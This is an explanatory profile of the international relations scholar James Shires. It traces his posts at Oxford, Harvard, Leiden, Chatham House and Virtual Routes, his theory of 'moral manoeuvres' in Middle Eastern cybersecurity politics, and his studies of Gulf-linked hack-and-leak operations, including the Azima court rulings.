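# James Shires: career and main publications on cybersecurity and international politics

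## Who is James Shires, and which posts has he held?

James Shires is a scholar of international relations who studies cybersecurity, particularly the different meanings that governments, companies and experts give to the word. Much of his research concerns Egypt and the Gulf states. He has worked at Harvard, Leiden University and the London think tank Chatham House, and he now runs Virtual Routes, a research and education organisation, with Max Smeets, another scholar of cyber conflict. Virtual Routes (2026) gave his title as co-director on 23 November 2026, when he gave a briefing in Vienna on AI and cybersecurity to a working group of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE).

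### Cybersecurity as a subject of international relations

A cybersecurity engineer wants to know how an intruder could get into a system and how to keep the intruder out. If a phone is infected with commercial spyware, which companies sell mainly to governments for secretly reading a target's phone or computer, the engineer looks for the flaw that let the spyware in, works out what data it copied, and helps the phone's maker fix the flaw. An international relations scholar studying the same case might ask who bought the spyware, which government allowed its export, how the buyer justified the choice of target, and whether any law or international agreement stood in the way. The scholar needs some grasp of the technology, because misunderstanding what the spyware can do leads to misjudging the politics too. But most of the scholar's evidence comes from laws, contracts, official statements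 and the habits of security professionals, rather than from code.

In his doctoral thesis, *Moral manoeuvres*, Shires poses the question of "who cybersecurity protects from what". The answer is obvious for a bank and a thief, but not when a government counts online criticism as a cybersecurity threat, since the same law can then protect a ministry's computers and expose a dissident's messages. Shires writes that the answer affects international agreements, laws and institutions, as well as surveillance by companies and states. If two governments agree to cooperate on cybersecurity, but one means keeping intruders out of networks and the other means keeping critics off the internet, they have agreed on much less than the text suggests.

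International relations scholars knew before Shires that states hold radically different ideas of cybersecurity, but they had mostly studied the United States, the European Union, Russia and China. Egypt and the six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) interested him because they have close military and security ties to the United States and Europe, but authoritarian features that look more like Russia's or China's.

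His topics have since widened. RUSI's *James Shires*, a biography on the website of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, lists cybersecurity expertise, digital authoritarianism (governments' use of technology to watch and control people), the regulation of spyware, and hack-and-leak operations, in which someone breaks into a target's accounts or devices and publishes the contents to do damage. In a November 2023 essay, he and Densua Mumford, an IR scholar at Leiden, looked well beyond the protection of states. According to the summary in E-IR's *Author profile* of the two, they argue that cybersecurity should theorise insecurity as experienced by marginalised groups, such as LGBTQI+ people, Black women and indigenous peoples.

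### Cambridge, Birkbeck and Oxford

Shires took a BA in philosophy at Cambridge, then an MSc in global governance and public policy at Birkbeck, University of London, and then a DPhil (Oxford's name for a PhD) in international relations at Oxford, according to ME Policy. None of his degrees is in computing. His training in philosophy perhaps shows in his doctoral thesis, which treats cybersecurity as a language of experts that mixes technical claims with claims about values.

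He submitted the thesis in August 2018, according to his biography on OxTalks, the university's listing of talks. Oxford's online archive gives a deposit date of 1 July 2019. The gap is normal, because Oxford students deposit the final version after submitting the thesis for examination and defending it in person.

By the time of that talk, with his doctorate still pending, he had won prizes for cybersecurity papers from The Hague Program for Cyber Norms, which researches rules for how states behave online; the German Marshall Fund, an American foundation focused on transatlantic relations; and the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a defence and security think tank. He had published a peer-reviewed article on ritual and risk among cybersecurity experts in the journal *Politics and Governance*, and a chapter on how the Gulf states govern cybersecurity was forthcoming. He was also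 writing policy papers and blog posts for readers outside universities, for the London School of Economics, the political-risk consultancy Oxford Analytica and the American defence and foreign policy site *War on the Rocks*. He has continued to write for both audiences, and his later jobs alternate between universities and organisations outside them.

Shires also held the first of his several part-time affiliations at Oxford. A biography from his student years by New America, a Washington think tank, describes him as a research affiliate of the university's Centre for Technology and Global Affairs, part of the Department of Politics and International Relations. He kept the affiliation after leaving for a job abroad.

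### Harvard and Leiden

Shires's first research post after submitting his thesis was a fellowship at Harvard, in the Cyber Security Project. The project belonged to the Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, a research centre in the Harvard Kennedy School, the university's school of public policy. His OxTalks biography describes him as a Belfer fellow who had submitted his thesis in August 2018 and expected the doctorate in 2019, so he was at Harvard at some point between submitting the thesis and completing the degree.

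He then moved to the Netherlands as an assistant professor at Leiden University's Institute of Security and Global Affairs in The Hague. His field was cybersecurity governance, the rules and institutions through which states, companies and others decide how to secure networks and who gets to make those decisions.

The evidence for when he held the Leiden post is indirect. ME Policy introduces him as a Leiden assistant professor beside his article "Co-opting cybersecurity in Egypt", dated 11 May 2021, so he was probably at Leiden by then. He had left by 10 November 2023, the date of his essay with Mumford, when E-IR described the Leiden job as a previous one. His first book, *The Politics of Cybersecurity in the Middle East*, came out between those two dates, in 2021.

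Several of his affiliations belong to the Leiden years:

- He remained connected to Harvard as a non-resident research fellow of the Belfer Center's Cyber Project. A non-resident fellow contributes to an institution's work while holding a main job somewhere else.
- He was a fellow of the Cyber Statecraft Initiative at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank on foreign policy. This has ended: the Atlantic Council now writes that he "was" a nonresident senior fellow.
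- He was an associate fellow of The Hague Program for Cyber Norms, which had given him a paper prize when he was a student. Later biographies use the name The Hague Program on International Cyber Security, and EU Cyber Direct's *Monica Kello*, a profile of another of its fellows, places it at Leiden University. The fellowship outlasted his job there, since he still had it in November 2023.

### Chatham House

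After Leiden, Shires became senior research fellow in cyber policy at Chatham House, a London think tank that studies international affairs and aims its work more at policy than at academic debate. He started sometime after May 2021 and held the post by 10 November 2023.

Shires is no longer at Chatham House. RUSI describes him as "previously" a senior research fellow there, and before that an assistant professor at Leiden. The biography is undated, but it calls the organisation he co-directs ECCRI CIC, which had been renamed Virtual Routes by early December 2024. Unless RUSI was using an old name, he had left Chatham House by about the end of 2024.

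Many online biographies of Shires are out of date. Hurst's *James Shires*, the author page at the publisher of his first book, still lists him at Leiden, as does EU Cyber Direct's *James Shires*, on the site of a project about European cyber diplomacy. Alibris' *James Shires*, a bookseller's page, lists him at Chatham House. The Atlantic Council's page describes its own fellowship in the past tense but the Leiden job in the present. A Chatham House author note calls him an assistant professor at Leiden, so it must date from before he joined the staff. These pages are accurate about posts he has held, but they are poor evidence of what he does now, and the dated notices from Virtual Routes in the autumn of 2026 should outweigh all of them.

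### ECCRI, ECCRI CIC and Virtual Routes

Shires now co-directs an organisation that began as a side project during his academic career. It consists of a charity and a company, both of which have changed their names.

The Charity Commission for England and Wales registered the European Cyber Conflict Research Initiative (ECCRI) as a charity on 10 August 2020. Its first trustees, the people legally responsible for running it, were Shires, Smeets and Monica Kaminska, a researcher on cyber conflict. The charity's entry in the public register, *Virtual Routes Community*, still lists all three, with Smeets as chair, and a fourth trustee, Jasmin Stadler, who joined in July 2024. The charity's legal purpose is to advance education about cyber conflict and statecraft. Its founding document mentions topics that broadly match Shires's field: national cyber strategies, the technologies of attack and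 defence, partnerships between governments and companies, and cooperation between countries to prevent or reduce cyber conflict.

ECCRI started very small. The accounts in Open Charities' *Virtual Routes Community* show a single grant of $70,000, then worth £49,593, from the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, an American philanthropy. By the end of 2021 the charity had spent £5,528 of it. It had no employees, paid its trustees nothing, and had to repay one of them £2,138 for loans and expenses that had kept it going. On this budget it ran an online festival and a monthly research seminar, and prepared a fellowship for young professionals, which drew 63 applicants. Shires signed the accounts for both 2021 and 2022 on the trustees' behalf. According to the Charity Commission's *Charity overview Virtual Routes Community*, the charity's income had grown to £134,840 by 2024, including £94,888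 from a government grant, and its trustees were still unpaid.

The company is called the European Cyber Conflict Research Incubator (ECCRI CIC), with "Incubator" in place of the charity's "Initiative". CIC stands for community interest company, a British legal form for businesses that exist to benefit the public. Such a company can trade and sign contracts, but the law prevents it from simply passing its assets to private owners. According to Cybil Portal's *The European Cyber Conflict Research Incubator CIC (ECCRI CIC)*, an entry in a directory of international cyber projects, the company's assets are tied to the ECCRI charity. The company was operating by 29 November 2023, when Google (2023) announced it as the partner of Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, in a programme to train students in cybersecurity across Europe. Shires was co-director of both the charity and the company.

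The company later became Virtual Routes, and the charity became Virtual Routes Community. Fondazione Mondo Digitale's *Agenda Malaga* lists Shires as a speaker from Virtual Routes at a meeting at Google's Málaga campus on 3 December 2024, so the new name was in use by then. The following month, *UNITBV* (2025), a notice from Transilvania University of Brașov, a Romanian university that had joined the Google programme, stated that Virtual Routes was formerly the European Cyber Conflict Research Incubator. The public register gives ECCRI as the charity's previous name. Co-director of ECCRI CIC, in an older biography of Shires, and co-director of Virtual Routes, in a newer one, are therefore the same job. Separately, he has been an unpaid trustee of the charity since the day it was registered.

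Virtual Routes no longer has "cyber conflict" in its name, and its stated purpose is also broader. It describes its concern as the effect of digital and emerging technologies on global affairs, which it addresses through research, education and work with policymakers, industry and the public. It has started a series of talks at its London office, Ironmonger House. The Hewlett Foundation, which paid for the charity's first year with $70,000, has granted it $1.25 million over three years for an observatory on emerging technology and security (Virtual Routes, *The Emerging Technology and Security Observatory*, 2026). The two directors, Shires and Smeets, share the public side of the work. In early October 2026, both contributed to an OSCE study visit on cybersecurity for national officials in Zug and Zurich (Virtual Routes, 2026).

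## What do his thesis and first book argue about cybersecurity?

In his thesis and first book, Shires argues that cybersecurity has no settled meaning in Egypt and the Gulf states, and that governments, companies and campaigners have all used this to their advantage. In the thesis, he sets out to explain the nature of cybersecurity in these seven states, whose mix of Western ties and authoritarian rule does not fit the usual account of international cyber politics.

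In that picture, states fall into two camps. The United States and European countries want an open internet that companies, governments and civil society groups run together, which is called multistakeholderism. Russia, China and Iran want cyber sovereignty, meaning state control over the networks and content within their borders. In *Between Multistakeholderism and Sovereignty* (2018), an essay for *War on the Rocks*, Shires pointed out that Egypt and the Gulf states belong partly to each camp. They censor widely, and Egypt's 2014 constitution makes the security of "information space" part of national security. But Britain relies on Oman to help it intercept communications, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) can see some American signals intelligence, and Western companies sell cybersecurity and surveillance products throughout the region.

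### Moral manoeuvres

*Moral manoeuvres* begins its argument with cybersecurity professionals and their shared language, or expert discourse. They might make a technical claim that a piece of software copies messages from a phone, and a value claim that the copying is malicious. An expert who calls the software a threat makes both claims at once, but an outsider may notice only the technical one.

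Shires next argues that the discourse leaves unclear who needs protection and from what. He attributes this to the technology and to professional incentives. His later article *Cyber-noir* (2019) gives two examples of the technological problem. An intruder can attack a website by typing code into the box where an ordinary user types a password, and both are text. Companies also pay testers to attack their systems with the same tools that criminals use. Inspecting a tool therefore often doesn't show whether someone used it legitimately. In *Enacting Expertise* (2018), Shires argues that experts can create new markets for themselves by bringing more kinds of problem into cybersecurity, which gives them little reason to insist on a narrow definition.

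Other people can then exploit the ambiguity through what Shires calls a moral manoeuvre, which he defines as altering the value claims and technological claims of an expert field for strategic gain. In Leiden University's *Book*, an interview about his first book, he names two conditions that make such manoeuvres easier. The field needs a lot of "symbolic capital", the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term for prestige, so that it attracts attention and money. It must also be esoteric, so that outsiders need considerable expertise to understand it. Prestige gives a ministry a reason to attach its policies to the field, and esotericism makes it harder for critics to catch the ministry out. Cybersecurity has plenty of both qualities, so it offers what Shires calls "rhetorical shelter", meaning that a government can defend as cybersecurity a measure that would be much more controversial if it were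 called censorship.

In his thesis, Shires identifies four moral manoeuvres. Human rights NGOs perform alignment by presenting spying on activists as a cybersecurity problem, which brings some of the field's money and prestige to their cause. Government organisations perform appropriation by stretching cybersecurity to fit an older and broader idea of national security, in which criticism of the state is a threat. International surveillance suppliers perform manipulation by marketing tools for breaking into phones as cybersecurity, although the field usually tries to prevent such break-ins. The wider cybersecurity industry performs elision by glossing over the question of who needs protecting from whom. It has good commercial reasons to do so because it sells to both private companies and security ministries.

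The list includes NGOs, so "moral" here clearly doesn't imply praise or blame. A campaigner who finds spyware on a dissident's phone and a company that sells the spyware both draw on the same ambiguity. Shires concludes that the four manoeuvres together preserve and even amplify the contradictions in cybersecurity.

### Cybercrime law and a Saudi blogger

Shires examined appropriation in a 2020 chapter on cybersecurity and cybercrime in Egypt and the Gulf, which he researched up to August 2018. In one case, he asks whether Raif Badawi, who ran a website for Saudi liberals, is a cybercriminal. The Saudi authorities arrested Badawi in June 2012 and charged him under several laws, including the 2007 cybercrime law, over posts that he and others had written. He was sentenced to ten years in prison and 1,000 lashes. He received the first fifty lashes in January 2015, and after international protests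 the authorities deferred the rest on health grounds.

Between 2006 and 2018, Egypt and the Gulf states drafted cybercrime laws that covered political speech online as well as economic crimes such as fraud. None of the seven states had joined the main international agreement on cybercrime, the Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention, by August 2018, though some cited it. The English version of Egypt's national technology strategy listed the convention among the sources of a draft cybercrime law, but the Arabic version left that paragraph out. Shires thinks the most plausible explanation is that the government wanted foreign readers to see the reference. Dubai's cybersecurity strategy listed "careful use of social media" as a basic precaution alongside firewalls and password management, which a resident could read as advice about suspicious links or as a warning about expressing political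 opinions.

The missing Egyptian paragraph is weak evidence of a deliberate manoeuvre, since two language versions of a document can differ for more ordinary reasons. The prosecutions are much better evidence, though it is unclear how much the word "cybercrime" contributed to them. The Saudi authorities had already questioned Badawi about his website in 2008, and they might well have jailed him anyway on other charges. The label may have helped more abroad. In his 2018 essay, Shires saw no sign that the American or British government had opposed the new cybercrime laws. But he also notes that the region's Western allies had long said little about human rights violations there, so their silence about these laws may have little to do with cybersecurity.

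He later wrote about Egypt again, with Bassant Hassib. In *Co-opting cybersecurity in Egypt*, Hassib and Shires (2021) argue that cybersecurity gives the government a way to "manipulate uncertainty".

### The book's four kinds of cybersecurity

In *The Politics of Cybersecurity in the Middle East* (Hurst, 16 December 2021), Shires keeps the moral manoeuvre as his core concept but organises the chapters by type of threat. His thesis had distinguished manoeuvres by who performs them. The book opens with three events from the summer of 2012: the Shamoon virus deleted data at the Saudi oil company Aramco, researchers detected the commercial spyware FinFisher, and the UAE revised its cybercrime law. Some experts would call all three cybersecurity, and others would not.

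The book has chapters on cyber conflict, targeted surveillance, information controls and foreign interference. Militaire Spectator's *The Politics of Cybersecurity in the Middle East* (2022), a review by the Dutch colonel B.M.J. Pijpers, shows how they fit together:

| | Breaking into systems | Controlling information |
|---|---|---|
| Between states | Cyber conflict | Foreign interference |
| Within a state | Targeted surveillance | Information controls |

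The account of cyber conflict runs from Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz that came to light in 2010, to the Shamoon attack on Aramco two years later. Iran responded to Stuxnet by building a cyber unit within its Revolutionary Guard, which then attacked Aramco. Intelligence agencies in the Gulf, Europe and the United States used the Aramco attack as proof of how destructive Iran was. According to Pijpers's summary, companies including Raytheon, Dell and BAE also grossly exaggerated the effects of Iranian attacks to win contracts in the Gulf. The attack on Aramco was real, so a moral manoeuvre can start from a true technical claim and exaggerate its implications.

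Two of the thesis's manoeuvres conflict over targeted surveillance. Human rights groups describe spyware as a violation of its targets' rights, while companies such as NSO Group, which makes the Pegasus spyware, describe their products as a form of cybersecurity. The chapter on information controls covers the cybercrime laws, and the one on foreign interference covers leaks, disinformation and the ownership of media companies. On this understanding of cybersecurity, a television channel can be a threat. Egypt and Saudi Arabia, for instance, boycotted the Qatari broadcaster Al Jazeera because they feared it was an arm of a foreign state.

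A small episode in January 2021 involved all of these meanings. Millions of people were leaving WhatsApp because of changes to its terms, and a research institute with ties to the Saudi government was promoting a local alternative called Pingme. The institute's director promised an app free from servers controlled by foreign agents, and another local expert promised that it had no security holes for hackers to use. But for Saudis who feared arrest over something they had written, an app that gave their own government easier access to their data was no safer. WhatsApp blamed the affair on misinformation.

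### Fieldwork among the experts

For the book, Shires combined interviews and observation in the region with leaked documents, official texts, companies' technical reports and press investigations. *Enacting Expertise* has the best figures on his fieldwork. Between October 2016 and November 2017, he attended seven cybersecurity conferences in Egypt, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Oman. He also searched online for every "Middle East" cybersecurity conference from 2007 to 2016 and found 165, rising from two in 2007 to 28 in 2016. Only 96 of their 1,177 speakers had spoken at more than three conferences and in more than one series, and four of those 96 were women. He kept meeting the same speakers, companies and government bodies, although the region's governments were often at odds.

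In the article, Shires argues that cybersecurity expertise is a performance, which people learn partly at these conferences. Company stands fill an outer area, and the talks take place in rooms further in. Speakers tell the audience that they are not giving a sales pitch, then return to their stands and explain why their product is better than its competitors. Shires doesn't think this is necessarily hypocritical. He argues that keeping the two spaces apart sustains an ideal of pure, disinterested knowledge, without which experts' claims would carry much less weight. The ideal also helps explain how moral manoeuvres can work, since people would have no reason to borrow the authority of a field that seemed purely commercial.

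Shires discusses the limits of his method. He watched experts perform but did not report how they saw their own performance. His "Oxford" name badge helped him gain access but also made some participants suspicious, because they associated the university with British intelligence.

*Cyber-noir*, published online in 2019 and in print in 2020, shifts the focus from conferences to names and images. Shires collected company names such as Digital Shadows and Carbon Black, stock photographs of hooded hackers, and "attack maps" on which neon lines flash across a dark world. He argues that experts absorb the mood of film noir, with its morally ambiguous private detectives, and so more readily accept practices such as hacking back at an attacker.

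This is the more speculative of the two articles. Its examples come mainly from the United States and Britain, and Shires concedes that a larger set of images would give stronger evidence. The direction of influence is also uncertain. Several of the firms have founders from the US National Security Agency, and people who used to break into computers for a government may be comfortable doing so regardless of their company's name.

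### Does the theory improve on its rivals?

Shires claims in his thesis that moral manoeuvres give a more nuanced account of how security fields emerge than securitisation theory does. That theory holds that an issue becomes a security issue when someone successfully presents it to an audience as a threat. In 2009, Lene Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum used it to describe cybersecurity as computer security plus securitisation. Shires objects that their formula treats computer security as a settled technical core, when experts also disagree about what belongs in it.

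Another difference is that securitisation usually heightens political tension, because the speaker wants exceptional measures, whereas a moral manoeuvre can reduce it by making a contentious policy look like routine technical work. Badawi's prosecution under a cybercrime law fits the second pattern well.

The gap between the theories is smaller than the thesis suggests, though. Hansen and Nissenbaum also wrote about "technification", in which people present a political question as a neutral matter for technical experts. Shires acknowledges strong affinities between his work on experts and the "Paris" school of securitisation research, which studies the everyday practices of security professionals. His main addition is to show how several groups use the same expert vocabulary for different purposes and what each stands to gain.

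Shires also claims that his thesis explains struggles over values better than research on cyber norms, the shared expectations about how states should behave online. Some norms researchers study "localisation", in which a state accepts an international norm and adapts it to local conditions. Shires argues that this cannot describe the cybercrime laws, because Egypt and the Gulf states had never accepted the Budapest Convention. They adopted its vocabulary for their own purposes. This seems right, although norms scholars were already using the word "appropriation" for changes that states make to norms. In his 2018 essay, Shires concluded that Western governments should expect their denunciations of Russia and China to have less effect if they put their alliances in the Middle East ahead of consistent norms.

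The theory's two enabling conditions, that a field is prestigious and hard to understand, are its least tested part. Cybersecurity met both in all the places Shires studied, so his cases cannot show that moral manoeuvres are rarer where either is missing. The prestige condition also seems to fit the later laws better than the early ones. Saudi Arabia passed its cybercrime law in 2007, a year for which he counted only two cybersecurity conferences in the region, although conferences are a rough measure of prestige. Shires told Leiden University that the concept of moral manoeuvres applies outside cybersecurity, and comparing cybersecurity with a less fashionable expert field would be a good test.

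### Reviews

Reviewers liked the book. Pijpers called it a very readable academic work that makes explicit what readers already half know, that calling something a cybersecurity issue is never neutral. He describes moral manoeuvres more harshly than Shires does, as self-interest under cover of a normatively "right" action, which is a little unfair to the NGOs. The publisher's publicity quotes a description of the book as "ambitious and deeply insightful" from *Survival*, the journal of the International Institute for Strategic Studies. The five endorsements printed by Hurst are weaker evidence, since two come from the heads of the Harvard and Atlantic Council programmes where Shires held fellowships.

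The most useful criticism came from an academic who reviewed the book alongside two others on internet politics. The reviewer praised it for bridging disciplines and had recommended it repeatedly, but found its strands hard to keep apart, especially targeted surveillance and information controls, which both concern censorship and human rights. In principle, the two differ because targeted surveillance requires breaking into a device. Pingme shows why this distinction is hard to maintain, since a government with access to a messaging app's data can read its critics' messages without breaking into anyone's phone.

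## What did he find out about hack-and-leak operations?

Shires found that hack-and-leak operations can easily backfire, because the hack can become a bigger story than the secrets it uncovers. He developed the idea in two articles about leaks connected with the Gulf, then extended it to disinformation in a 2021 conference paper.

The best-known hack-and-leak operation took place before the 2016 US presidential election. According to American investigators, Russian intelligence agencies stole emails from the Democratic National Committee, which runs the Democratic Party, and had them published. In *Hack-and-Leak Operations*, Shires (2019) pointed out that most researchers studied only half of such an event. Cybersecurity specialists examined the intrusion but not the public debate that followed, while media scholars traced the leaked material through that debate without considering how it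 was obtained. Shires argued that hack-and-leak operations are a distinct category and that researchers should study both halves together.

### The Saudi leak of 2015

His main case was a leak that cybersecurity researchers had overlooked. In May 2015, during Saudi Arabia's war in Yemen, a group calling itself the Yemen Cyber Army released documents from the Saudi foreign ministry. WikiLeaks began publishing a large collection of them the following month. Shires treats such operations as ways of making a target look illegitimate, and he explains their impact by their technical characteristics, their social and political context, and their intended audiences. A researcher can use these factors to decide what to examine, but they don't by themselves predict which leaks will do damage.

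Shires also suggested that the Saudi leak could have been an experiment by the same Russian actors who later attacked the DNC, but this remains unproven. *Attributing digital covert action* (2024), a detailed reinvestigation, attributes at least one component of the wider campaign to Iranian intelligence. One clue is that an email address linked to the Iranian owner of a leak website had accessed the site of *Al-Hayat*, a pan-Arab newspaper, at least four days before the Yemen Cyber Army defaced it that April. A Russian role is still possible, since the attribution covers only part of the campaign, and the American and British governments warned in 2019 that a Russian group had exploited Iranian hackers' operations.

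In July 2015, after the Saudi leak, Iranian media reported that a leaked cable showed Saudi Arabia bribing the UN's investigator of human rights in Iran. WikiLeaks asked one of the outlets which cable it meant, and *The Guardian* reported that the document was a forgery, with a letterhead assembled from two real ones. The forgers had used the reputation of a genuine leak to make a fake document believable, a problem Shires took up in 2021.

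### Four leaks in American politics

Shires worried that academics and policymakers relied too heavily on the DNC case. In *The Simulation of Scandal* (2020), an article for a special issue of the *Texas National Security Review* edited by Max Smeets and Robert Chesney, he compared four later leaks. All four took place in the United States between October 2016 and January 2019, so the political and media environment stayed roughly constant. Gulf governments were publicly accused in every case and denied every accusation.

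- Farhad Azima, an Iranian-American aviation businessman, was in a legal dispute with RAKIA, the investment fund of Ras Al Khaimah, one of the seven emirates of the UAE. In 2016, websites calling him a scammer appeared with links to his emails. Azima blamed RAKIA, which denied involvement. A journalist named in the leaked files blamed Iran.
- Yusuf Al-Otaiba was the UAE's ambassador in Washington. In June 2017, three days before the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Bahrain and Egypt broke with Qatar, a group called GlobalLeaks sent his emails to American news organisations. Suspicion fell on Qatar and Russia, but GlobalLeaks denied allegiance to any government.
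- Elliott Broidy, a Republican lobbyist, had extensive business ties to the UAE. From March 2018, news organisations published his emails, which they had received from a group called L.A. Confidential. Broidy sued Qatar, but an American court dismissed the case because it had no jurisdiction over a foreign state.
- Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, also owned *The Washington Post*. In January 2019, the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid, published a story about his private life based on his text messages. His investigator concluded that Saudi Arabia had gained access to his phone, which the Saudi government denied.

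The Bezos case fits the category least well. A technical report on his phone, which reached the press in January 2020, contained only circumstantial evidence of Saudi spyware. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that a personal contact had given the tabloid the messages. Shires notes that both accounts could be true. But if the contact was the only source, the case was not a hack-and-leak operation, even if someone had also hacked Bezos's phone.

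### The revealer and the revealed

Shires calls hack-and-leak operations the "simulation of scandal", deliberate attempts to direct public moral judgement against a target. He takes the idea of simulation from the French philosopher Jean Baudrillard, who wrote that Watergate was not a scandal but had succeeded in imposing the idea that it was one. The leaked documents can be genuine, but the leaker constructs the scandal by pointing to a gap between the standards people expect of the target and the target's actual conduct. Shires calls this gap "normative dissonance". In the DNC leak, the gap was between Hillary Clinton's image of trust and competence and her opponents' picture of "crooked Hillary".

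A leaker can lose control of the scandal. Shires explains how using the Arabic words *kāshif* (the revealer) and *makshūf* (the revealed), which he takes from Tarek El-Ariss, a scholar of Arab digital culture. When a supposed activist group publishes an ambassador's emails, the group is the *kāshif* and the ambassador is the *makshūf*. If reporters then find that a rival government stole the emails, the roles reverse and that government becomes the *makshūf*. Hacking tools give leakers easy access to private information, but they also endanger leakers by leaving them with an intrusion to hide.

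Two propaganda websites show what each side wanted the public to see. Qatarileaks, which published negative stories about Qatar, covered Broidy's accusation that Qatar had hacked him and never mentioned the Al-Otaiba emails. Emiratesleaks, which published negative stories about the UAE, covered the contents of Broidy's emails and left out the hacking accusation.

Leakers and their targets can switch roles more than once. Broidy's lawsuits relied on phone records and WhatsApp messages from people who worked for Qatar's public relations firms, and no public evidence showed how his side had got them. *The New York Times* suggested that someone had also secretly recorded a private conversation. Shires observes that if Broidy's investigators had been recording and leaking private conversations, they could be exposed next.

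### What the headlines were about

To measure who was winning, Shires searched Google for each case in June 2019 and took the top 50 results, though the Azima search produced only 31. He used a clean browser with an internet address in the eastern United States to reduce the effect of personalisation. He then judged from each headline whether the article was mainly about the hack or the contents of the leak.

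Coverage came in short bursts, with a new one each time the leakers released more documents. The stories about Al-Otaiba were mostly about the leak, so the leakers largely succeeded in drawing attention to what they revealed. The stories about Bezos were mostly about the hack. Coverage of Azima and Broidy was split roughly evenly between the hack and the leak.

These measurements are rough. Shires coded the articles himself, and another reader might have classified some differently. Headlines also don't always reflect what an article covers. He concedes that his method may undercount stories about leaks, particularly in the Bezos case, where editors had little reason to use the word "leak" in a headline about a celebrity's private life. This is a problem because the Bezos case is his only clear example of coverage of the hack overtaking coverage of the leak. He also acknowledges that some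 stories about the hack may have been a pretext for discussing Bezos's private life again.

Shires considers several possible explanations for the differences. The target's politics don't explain them, since only Broidy had a clear party affiliation in the United States and his coverage was evenly split. The type of scandal doesn't explain them either, because the Al-Otaiba and Bezos leaks both dealt with private conduct but had opposite results. The leakers' skill also doesn't seem to be the reason, since all four operations apparently used fairly simple techniques and the suspected governments all had plenty of money.

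He finds two other explanations more promising. A leaker who poses as an activist may draw attention to the documents, even if the pose isn't very convincing. A target who fights back in public gives journalists a different story to write, about hackers and foreign governments.

| Target | Activist cover | Target's response | Focus of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azima | None | Lawsuits | Evenly split |
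| Al-Otaiba | GlobalLeaks | Played down the emails | Mostly the leak |
| Broidy | L.A. Confidential | Publicity, lawsuits and a technical investigation | Evenly split |
| Bezos | None | Publicity, including his own account, lawsuits and a technical investigation | Mostly the hack |

Activist cover alone doesn't explain the coverage. Leakers posed as activists in the Al-Otaiba and Broidy cases but not in the Azima and Bezos cases, yet coverage differed within each pair. The target's response explains somewhat more, because Al-Otaiba was the only one who didn't fight back and the only one whose coverage stayed mostly on the leak. But Broidy and Bezos both fought hard and got different results. Cover could account for that difference, since Broidy's leakers posed as activists and Bezos's didn't. Even then, Azima's case is hard to explain, because he sued, faced no activist group, and still got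 evenly split coverage.

Shires presents the two explanations as complementary, which is reasonable, but his four cases can't show how much each contributes. None of them includes a target who had no activist opponent and stayed quiet, and the targets differ in many other ways. Bezos was far more famous than Azima and owned a newspaper. His leak consisted of a few messages and photographs, whereas the others involved large collections of emails that could feed several rounds of stories. Shires thinks this difference may have mattered. A target's response may also depend on the evidence. Broidy could run a campaign about hacking partly because his investigators had found traces of the intrusion.

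Shires also acknowledges that the cases were still developing as he wrote and that he had no data on how people received the stories on social media. He inferred impact mostly from news articles, although he recorded some direct consequences. *The Wall Street Journal* dismissed a reporter over his contacts with Azima, for example, while Broidy and Al-Otaiba soon returned to their usual Washington circles. The leakers' aims are uncertain too. Some may have wanted to spread doubt and apathy, in which case evenly split coverage might have suited them well. Shires adds that he can't claim complete objectivity, because his own judgements about which sources to believe are part of the continuing argument over each scandal.

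The journalists in these cases generally knew that someone was using them, but published if they thought the material newsworthy. Reporters still face this choice, and Di Salvo (2026) writes in *Hacked, Leaked, Reported* that they increasingly work with hacked data from sources whose motives are unclear.

### The Azima rulings since 2020

*The Simulation of Scandal* relies on an English judgment of May 2020 that no longer stands. RAKIA had sued Azima for fraud, using documents from the hacked data, and Azima had counterclaimed that RAKIA was responsible for the hack. The judge largely upheld RAKIA's case and found the hacking claim unproven. Shires reported that the judge ordered Azima to pay about $4 million and treated the leaked material as decisive.

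New evidence then emerged. Brick Court Chambers, whose barristers represented Azima, said it included phishing emails discovered after a tip-off from Thomson Reuters, and signs that an agent of RAKIA had paid an Indian firm to do the hacking. In March 2021, the Court of Appeal sent the hacking claim for retrial before a different judge. The Law Gazette reported that the court declined to decide who was responsible for the hacking and let the fraud findings against Azima stand.

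The case against RAKIA grew stronger before the retrial. Brick Court Chambers' *Judgments in favour of Emirati sovereign wealth fund set aside* (2024) describes hundreds of pages of reports prepared for RAKIA that contained Azima's private data long before any of it appeared online. An investigator admitted that the evidence he had given at the first trial was concocted. RAKIA withdrew in June 2022 and told the court that it was content for judgment to be entered against it.

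Mr Justice Michael Green gave Azima judgment on the hacking claim in the High Court of Justice's *Ras Al Khaimah Investment Authority v Farhad Azima & Ors* (2023). This was a default judgment, which a court can give when the other side stops defending itself, and the judge noted that it does not decide the merits. The High Court of Justice's *Order* (2024), dated 25 March, also set aside the 2020 judgments and the 2021 appeal judgment, on Azima's claim that RAKIA had obtained them by fraud. The judge awarded Azima £200,000 for non-financial harm and £100,000 in exemplary damages, which punish a wrongdoer, along with much larger sums for legal costs. RAKIA also had to take all reasonable steps to remove the leaked data from the internet.

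RAKIA is therefore liable in English law for the hacking, but only by default. RAKIA won the only contested trial of the question, in 2020, but the court has since set that result aside. No court has retried RAKIA's original fraud accusations and found them false. The other defendants settled, including Dechert, an American law firm that had advised RAKIA. Related lawsuits in the United States also ended without the firm admitting liability, according to Insurance Journal's *Dechert Law Firm Settles Claims It Used Hired Hackers* (2025). In a September 2024 statement published by FinChannel (2024), Azima said that RAKIA had ignored the court's orders and refused to pay.

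The rulings overturn the judgment against Azima, one of the most concrete successes Shires recorded for any of the four leaks. They also fit his theory well. RAKIA began as the accuser, with a stolen archive of its opponent's emails to support its case, and ended as the party whose conduct the judge called "egregious". But the change took more than seven years and happened mostly in court, so a count of headlines from June 2019 could not have captured it.

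### Leaks about leaks

Shires returned to the subject in *Windmills of the Mind* (2021), a paper in the proceedings of the 13th International Conference on Cyber Conflict, organised by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn. In it, he asks how a dispute about particular documents can grow into a dispute between worldviews.

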